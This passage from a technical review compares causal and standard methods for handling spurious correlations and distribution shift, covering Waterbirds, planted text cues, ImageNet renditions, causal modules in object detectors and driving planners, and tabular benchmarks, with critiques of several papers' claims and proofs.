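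Kirichenko and colleagues report that the network's score for each class on Waterbirds is close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, which helps explain why such different methods work on this dataset. Averaging the class score over many backgrounds replaces the background's contribution with a value that is the same for every image. Giving the background features no weight in the final layer would rank the images in the same order and needs only one pass through the network.

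However, last-layer retraining needs group-balanced data, so somebody has to know that the background is the problem and label it for at least a few hundred images. In causal terms, the developer has a small sample from a second regime in which the spurious link is absent. The methods for photographs and text discussed here are meant to work without such a sample, so it would be unfair to conclude from the gap between 92.9% and 77.9% that the causal method is simply worse.

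The baselines also differ between the two papers. Ordinary training scores 52.0% in Mao and colleagues' paper and 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues', and Group DRO scores 76.9% and 91.4%, although both papers start from a pretrained ResNet-50. Mao and colleagues put a small classifier on top of the pretrained network's representation, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tune the network, which may account for part of the gap. The causal method's 77.9% is only three points above ordinary training in the later paper. Two other methods in that paper, which use group labels only to choose their settings, reached 86.7% and 88.5%.

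### Where Waterbirds stands in 2026

The benchmark is nearly saturated for methods that can use group labels. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists last-layer retraining at 92.3% and Group DRO at 91.6%, both with a ResNet-50. The harder version has no images with the wrong background, so it can't be used to build a balanced set.

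Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, handle that version by varying the background themselves. They worked with CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models trained on images and captions. Their method has two stages:

1. Cut a bird out of its photograph, paste it onto many random backgrounds, and average the model's embeddings of the resulting images. This average serves as a target for that bird.
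2. Train the model so that its embedding of the bird on any new background is close to the target.

The averaging works because these models represent a scene roughly as the sum of an object part and a background part. Over many random backgrounds, the background part tends toward a constant that gives no clue to the type of bird. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the background matches the bird in 95% or 100% of the training images.

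| Method | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New final layer, ordinary training | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced data | 91.3% | n/a | 92.2% | n/a |
| Ordinary classification training on the pasted images | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| Training toward the averaged targets | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

This is closer to a real intervention than any of the adjustment methods. Those methods have to estimate the label for a bird on a background it never appeared with, whereas Zaazou and Thomas make the picture. They can do this because they know the background is the nuisance and can cut it away. Rough cutouts are good enough, and as few as 50 separate objects gave results within 3% of the full set, provided each appeared on enough backgrounds. But there is no equivalent for a confounder that nobody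 can identify, or for one spread through the wording of a review.

Researchers still use Waterbirds as a controlled test, but its scores can depend heavily on which training images are chosen. *Mind the Tail* (2026) studies how to choose a small training subset. With the number of images from each group held fixed, choosing easy images gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.0% and choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%. This difference of about 12 points is twice the gain that Mao and colleagues got from averaging.

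### Replication and larger models

Nobody appears to have independently replicated the text or image results. Yu and colleagues ran everything on the base version of BERT, which dates from 2018, and nobody appears to have tried their method with planted cues on a larger language model. Using older models isn't unusual in this field. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) follows earlier work in using BERT for text and a ResNet-50 for images.

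The results may not carry over to larger models. A larger model might learn to recognize sentiment from fewer examples, which would leave less for the method to fix, as extra training data did for BERT. In an earlier version of their paper, Yu and colleagues say that pretrained models are already quite resilient and that planting a cue that misleads them takes considerable effort. But a larger model can also learn a subtler cue.

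Some evidence suggests that making models larger doesn't remove the problem by itself. *SpurLens* (2025) showed Waterbirds images to several open-source multimodal language models and asked whether each image contained a waterbird. All the models did noticeably worse when the background was misleading, although nobody had trained them on the benchmark. However, the birds in these images are pasted onto the backgrounds, and the unnatural look may cause some of the errors.

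### From planted cues to real confounders

Planted cues help researchers study mechanism because the experimenter knows the right answer. Adding "xxxx" to "the" doesn't change anyone's opinion of a product, so a model whose score falls when the link between the suffix and the label weakens must have been using the suffix. The reviews are otherwise the same, which rules out most other explanations, and this is rarely possible with observational data.

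A control with no usable cue also helps. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) includes one in which a model distinguishes animals from plants, and the groups are defined by whether the picture comes from Asia or Europe, which is hard to infer from the image. An equivalent for text would be to plant suffixes at random in the training data. If the causal method still beat standard fine-tuning with this control, its advantage would have to come from something other than adjusting for confounding, such as reduced overfitting.

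Planting a cue creates an unusually simple kind of dependence between the cue and the label. In the stop-word benchmark, the experimenters choose each review's suffix based on its label, so the suffix is an effect of the label and there is no hidden common cause. The stable prediction is the probability of the label given the review without its suffix.

The adjustment formula gets p(y | do(x)) wrong. Suppose the wording of a review makes a positive label 90% likely, the suffix agrees with the label 90% of the time, and both suffixes are equally common. The probability of a positive label rises to 0.99 with the suffix that goes with positive reviews and falls to 0.50 with the other. The formula averages these to 0.74, but the right answer is 0.90. Both values give a positive prediction, so an F1 score can't reveal the error. The benchmarks therefore test whether a model ignores a cue, not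 whether it estimates p(y | do(x)) correctly.

Planting a cue also guarantees overlap, since the experimenters can put either suffix on any review. With a real confounder, some combinations of opinion and wording may never occur, for example if a website sells only one kind of product. Real confounders may also be harder to spot than a string of x's, which a developer could delete with one line of code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody clearly understands how spurious correlations arise in complex real settings, and they urge careful thought before applying such methods where the stakes are high.

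The size of the shift is artificial too. The biggest gains appear when a link of 90% falls to 10%, a nearly complete reversal. When it falls to 70%, the full method gains only about two points over standard fine-tuning on each benchmark, and when it doesn't change, there is little or nothing to gain.

An ablation by Zaazou and Thomas shows that a model can score well on a benchmark with planted cues and still do badly on real photographs. They replaced the averaged target for each bird with a random vector, using one vector for all waterbirds and another for all landbirds. The model still reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on the synthetic images. On real photographs, its worst-group accuracy was as low as 11.7%, because it had learned to ignore the pasted backgrounds but had lost most of its earlier information about birds.

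## Natural shifts and the case for using every feature

When experimenters plant cues in the data, they control what changes between training and test. Natural shifts, such as from photographs of dogs to sketches or from patients in one state to patients in another, are closer to the shifts that occur in deployment, but they are harder to interpret because several things usually change at once.

### Sketches, cartoons and changed backgrounds

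Mao and colleagues also trained classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and tested them on two sets of pictures in other styles. ImageNet-Rendition contains art, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of all 1,000 classes. A third test, ImageNet-9, puts photographed objects on misleading backgrounds, so it is closer to Waterbirds than to a natural shift.

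The experiments started from six pretrained networks, three trained on unlabeled images and three on labeled images. One comparison method was RSC (representation self-challenging), which uses no causal graph and penalizes the features that ordinary training relies on most. The table gives the average accuracy for each group of three networks. "Single pass" is the causal method's network without averaging over other images.

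| Test and pretraining | Ordinary training | RSC | Single pass | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendition, without labels | 32.2% | 30.2% | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| Rendition, with labels | 29.0% | 35.6% | 33.9% | 35.0% |
| Sketch, without labels | 22.1% | 18.9% | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Sketch, with labels | 17.6% | 25.2% | 23.0% | 25.7% |
| Changed backgrounds, without labels | 20.8% | n/a | 21.9% | 22.6% |

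The full method gains only one or two points over ordinary training for networks pretrained without labels, and six to eight points for networks pretrained with labels. RSC does about as well as the full method on the networks pretrained with labels. On ImageNet-Rendition, RSC beats the causal method for two of the three networks, by 1.1 and 1.8 points. Mao and colleagues suggest that pretraining with labels may have discarded some of the causal information.

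Averaging helps in every row. With networks pretrained without labels, the single pass is worse than ordinary training on both sketches and renditions, and averaging more than makes up the difference. But this may have nothing to do with confounding. Averaging over 256 images also makes a prediction less noisy, and the patches come from photographs like the ones the classifier trained on, whereas patches cut from a sketch would be unfamiliar to it.

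The scores for sketches and renditions are probably a little high for every method, because Mao and colleagues had no separate test set and reported the best validation accuracy.

### Adjustment modules in object detectors

More recent vision systems add a "causal" module to a large pretrained network. An object detector has to find and name every object in a picture, and researchers score it by *mean average precision* (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed objects and false alarms.

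Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge*, claim to implement front-door adjustment. They keep a pretrained network frozen and insert a trainable block between it and the detector. In one test, they trained on 2,975 street scenes from Cityscapes and tested on BDD100K, a different collection of driving images. The other tests went from clear to foggy streets, from photographs to artwork, from sunny days to bad weather or night, and from clear to dark or foggy drone images. The table gives mAP with DINOv3, the strongest of their pretrained networks. The middle column shows results for their reimplementation of an earlier front-door module.

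| Test | Frozen DINOv3 | Earlier front-door module | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different driving images | 57.8 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| Fog | 57.7 | 60.5 | 61.6 |
| Weather and night | 48.6 | 48.2 | 50.8 |
| Drone images | 47.1 | 46.8 | 48.4 |
| Artwork | 72.7 | 71.6 | 73.3 |

Bridge improves on the frozen network in all five tests, by 0.6 to 3.9 points. The gains are larger with the older DINOv2, at 3.4 to 5.4 points. The earlier module makes the detector worse in three of the five tests, so a front-door derivation doesn't guarantee an improvement.

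The block probably does not perform front-door adjustment. Hong and colleagues approximate the formula by adding two averages, one of the mediator's features for the current image and one of the features of all images. The second average is the same for every input, so adding it would shift all features by a constant, and the next layer could learn to cancel most of that shift. But the block actually adds the current image's own features, reweighted and projected onto a small set of learned directions called a *low-rank basis*. This filters the image's features without using any other image at prediction time.

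The ablation on foggy streets fits this reading. The low-rank basis alone raises DINOv3's score from 57.7 to 60.9, and the part meant to gather information across images adds another 0.7. Compression doesn't seem essential either, since a basis with 90% as many directions as the original features still scores 60.9. The ablation lacks a comparison with an ordinary trainable block of the same size.

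In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) present their method, Cauvis, as a form of back-door adjustment. It adds learned vectors, or *prompts*, to a frozen network and lets them interact with the image's features. Their argument that this is equivalent to back-door adjustment assumes that causal features produce the strongest patterns in the network's attention and that spurious features produce weak ones. But a reliable shortcut can also produce a strong pattern. In their own preliminary experiment, truck detection on unbiased test images fell by 21% when they raised the share of white trucks in the training data from 75% to 90%. They acknowledge that the equivalence holds only in an ideal case.

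The detectors were trained on clear daytime scenes and tested in fog, in rain at dusk and at night, and on clear nights. Averaged over these conditions and clear daytime, the full method scores 60.7. It scores 54.3 without the prompts and their adapter, and 34.2 when DINOv2 is also removed. About three-quarters of the total gain therefore comes from DINOv2, the stronger pretrained network. The headline improvement of 31.4 points, for rain at dusk, is over a method that didn't use DINOv2. A standard detector with DINOv2 already beats that method by 25.8 points.

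Li and colleagues also compare Cauvis with other ways of adapting the same frozen networks, which is the closest any of these papers comes to controlling for added capacity. With DINOv2, the best alternative scores 59.7, one point below Cauvis. With two other networks, the gaps are 0.9 and 1.5 points. The alternatives are not presented as causal methods. They also aren't matched to Cauvis in size, so even its lead of about one point may not come from adjustment.

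### A dictionary of driving contexts

*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) plans a car's path from camera images. It runs an existing planner, VAD, on the training set and clusters VAD's internal features into dictionaries, with 10 entries for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for the movements of other road users. It then trains a new planner that estimates the part of each feature that the dictionary can account for, and subtracts some of that part.

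CausalVAD weights each entry by its similarity to the current scene, which is closer to p(z | x) than to the p(z) used in back-door adjustment, and then subtracts the result. This resembles removing color from digit images, except that nobody recorded the confounder. Tang and colleagues call the method a tractable approximation and say they do not prove identifiability.

On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives, the planned path was on average 0.54 meters from the human driver's, compared with 0.74 meters for a small version of VAD, and the collision rate was 0.11%, compared with 0.44%. Tang and colleagues call this the lowest path error among the methods compared, but their table lists another planner, ORION, at 0.34 meters. These results come from the dataset's standard validation split, which has no deliberate shift, so, as with the skin-lesion images, much of the improvement probably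 doesn't come from removing shortcuts.

There is also some evidence that the causal planner is robust. Without further training, it outperformed VAD in two driving simulators. In the harder one, its success rate was 19.4%, compared with 14.2% for small VAD and 48.6% for the best system listed. When the researchers set the car's recorded speed to zero, path errors grew about ninefold for both planners, so the causal planner was no more robust in relative terms. At an unrealistic 100 meters per second, however, its error grew elevenfold, compared with 25-fold for VAD.

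In the ablation, each kind of subtraction module helps, and using both helps more. The modules add only 4% to the planner's parameters, so size alone may not explain the gain. Tang and colleagues don't report a version with the same modules and a dictionary of random vectors, which would test whether the dictionary's contents matter.

### Causal features or all features?

Evidence from tabular data, by contrast, favors using every feature. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks and sorted each task's features by their likely causal relation to the label. According to Reddy and colleagues, models that used every feature did better than those restricted to causal features, both on data like the training data and in new domains.

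Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on datasets from TableShift, a benchmark with tasks such as predicting hospital readmission or who receives food stamps. They used three nested sets of features. The "causal" set contains only features with a well-established effect on the label. The "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly affect it, including some that the label may affect in turn. The last set contains everything. These are average accuracies in new domains:

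| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Variance risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The last two methods look for relationships that hold in every training domain, and they do worst. XGBoost's accuracy drops by 11.3 points from familiar to new domains with causal features and by 8.2 points with all features, so the causal set isn't more stable for that model.

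However, most of the improvement comes from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features helps two methods and slightly hurts the other three. So these results are mainly evidence against a cautious shortlist that leaves out real causes of the label, and weaker evidence that features with no causal role help.

Selecting causal features also differs from adjustment, which changes how a model uses its features. In the binary example, x causes the label, but conditioning on it is still unstable. Reddy and colleagues didn't include an adjustment method in their comparison. The bike-rental test did, and ordinary regression had a lower average error than the adjustment method.

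### The explanation from hidden confounding

Reddy and colleagues attribute these results to changes in the distribution of hidden confounders, and they use information theory to argue that no single invariant relationship is then enough. The *mutual information* I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let F be the features a model extracts from the input, Ŷ its prediction and σ the regime, which they treat as a random variable. Their central proposition is

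I(Y; Ŷ) = I(F; Y | σ) − I(F; Y | Ŷ).

The left side is how informative the prediction is about the label. On the right, the first term is how informative the features are within each regime, and the second is the information in the features that the prediction leaves unused. To predict well, then, a model should learn the relationships that hold within particular regimes and use them fully. The stated assumptions are:

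- A hidden confounder U affects both the input and the label.
- Regimes differ in p(u).
- Either the input causes the label or the label causes the input.
- The prediction depends on the input only through F.

The proof starts from an exact identity with one more term on the right side, which can be written in two ways:

D = I(Y; σ) − I(Y; σ | F) = I(F; σ) − I(F; σ | Y).

If the input causes the label, the paper argues from the graph that the first expression can't be negative and the second can't be positive, so D must be zero. But a graph shows which variables can be dependent, and it doesn't generally determine whether conditioning makes a dependence larger or smaller.

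The binary example shows that the proposition can fail. Suppose two regimes are equally common, with P(U = 1) equal to 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other, and X equals U with probability 0.9 in both. A predictor that outputs x shares 0.39 bits of information with the label, but the right side of the proposition is 0.26 bits. The values differ because x also gives information about which regime a case came from. The result therefore needs an extra condition, D = 0, which doesn't follow from the assumptions.

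Mutual information also ignores the direction of a relationship. Reddy and colleagues point out that a classifier that always answers a yes-or-no question wrongly is maximally informative by this measure. Likewise, a spurious feature whose link to the label has reversed may be as informative as before, but a model that learned the old link will use it wrongly.

#### Simulations and measurements

Their simulation supports the practical point more convincingly. Within each regime, the label rises with the input, but a regression on the pooled data shows it falling because the regimes differ in U. Adding summary statistics of each regime's inputs, such as the mean and standard deviation, to the regression corrected the direction. Adding a proxy for U reduced the error further. The summary statistics don't require labels, so a developer could compute them in a new regime.

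On the real datasets, they report that the right side of their proposition rises with accuracy across methods. They also take the measured shifts in inputs, labels and the relation between them as a sign of hidden confounding. Some of these measurements can't be right, because a yes-or-no label can't share more than one bit of information with anything, and in seven of the eight datasets the estimated information that the regime adds about the label is between 1.9 and 2.1. Even if the measurements were accurate, the shifts could have other explanations, such as different rules for assigning the label.

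In a further proposition, Reddy and colleagues correctly argue that including a proxy for the confounder makes the features more informative within a regime if the proxy adds information about the label. They also argue that it makes the relation between features and label change less across regimes, but this step relies on the claim that conditioning "usually" reduces mutual information. In the lung-cancer example, aspirin use is a proxy for smoking, and using it makes the diagnosis less stable because hospitals differ in how they prescribe aspirin. Proxies are safer when their relation to the confounder stays fixed.

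### Relearning an unstable feature without labels

If a feature's meaning changes, a developer could learn the new meaning instead of discarding the feature. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this with unlabeled data from the new domain. The paper's example is colored digits, where the task is again to tell low digits from high ones. Shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every domain. Color predicts the label better in training, but its relation to the label changes between domains.

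Their method uses shape to guess the labels of the new images, learns how color relates to those guesses, corrects for the errors in them, and combines both features. Suppose the shape-based guess is "high" for 30% of the red digits in a new domain. If h is the share of red digits that really are high, then

0.75h + 0.25(1 − h) = 0.30,

so h = 0.10. Red is now strong evidence of a low digit, even if it indicated a high one in training. If both classes are equally common and a red digit has a "high" shape, shape gives odds of 3 to 1 in favor of "high" and color gives odds of 1 to 9. Together they give 1 to 3, or a 25% chance that the digit is high. If green is equally strong evidence of a high digit, using color correctly gives 90% accuracy in this domain, compared with 75% for shape alone.

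This requires three conditions:

- **Stability.** The label is independent of the regime given the stable features.
- **Informativeness.** The stable features help predict the label in the new domain.
- **Complementarity.** The stable and unstable features are independent given the label and the regime.

The equation for h depends on complementarity because it assumes that shape is misleading equally often for red and green digits of the same class. If red ink made digits harder to read, the correction would be wrong. Reviews may well violate this condition. People praise a battery and a burger in different words, so wording is correlated with the website even among positive reviews.

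The method also needs a stable predictor to start from, and hidden confounding can make one hard to find. Two of the three conditions fail in the example with C and Φ, because even C alone has an unstable relation to the label, and C and Φ remain dependent given the label. Reddy and colleagues note that ordinary training is still competitive with the method on a medical dataset that wasn't built for this problem.

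### Which shifts favor which predictor

The binary example can show when relying on a confounded feature improves prediction. The table compares the log loss (lower is better) of the ordinary and interventional predictors, and now includes a change in p(u).

| Change between training and test | Ordinary | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| P(U = 1) rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
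| X equals U with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| X is unrelated to U | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| X equals U with probability 0.1 | 1.12 | 0.77 |

If only p(u) changes, the ordinary predictor loses almost nothing, because x is still the same kind of evidence about U. The word "Amazon" would still point to the same kinds of customer, though some would be more common. The interventional predictor's target also changes, and even a developer who knew the new interventional values would have a log loss of 0.46, worse than ordinary prediction. The interventional predictor does better than the ordinary one once the link between X and U has mostly disappeared or reversed.

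Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, study linear models in which the distribution of the confounder U shifts. A two-feature version of their model has a feature X₁ that U doesn't affect, a feature X₂ = U + noise, and a label Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + U + noise. If U has mean zero and variance v, and the noise in X₂ has variance 1, the best coefficient on X₂ is β₂ + v/(v + 1). When v rises from 1 to 4, the coefficient goes from β₂ + 0.5 to β₂ + 0.8. The best predictor changes, but the confounder's contribution to the coefficient stays positive.

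Dharmakeerthi and colleagues prove that a predictor restricted to X₁, the part of the input that the confounder doesn't affect, has the same best coefficients in every regime. This predictor loses whatever accuracy X₂ could have added. To find X₁, they use unlabeled data from the new regime and penalize directions whose variances and covariances change. A setting controls how much accuracy to give up for stability.

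This partly reconciles the two bodies of evidence. The planted-cue experiments produced their largest gains when they reversed a link. In the tabular tasks, models that used every feature remained fairly accurate in new domains, which would be surprising if the links between their most useful features and the outcome had reversed. Those shifts were probably milder, or changed the mix of people more than how the features relate to the outcome. But nobody has measured this directly, because the confounders are hidden.

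Some natural shifts fit neither account. Reddy and colleagues mention that states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. A household with the same income and hidden circumstances may qualify in one state but not in another, so p(y | x, u) changes. Both p(y | x) and p(y | do(x)) can then be wrong in a new state, and a developer would need to know that state's rules or get some labeled cases from it.
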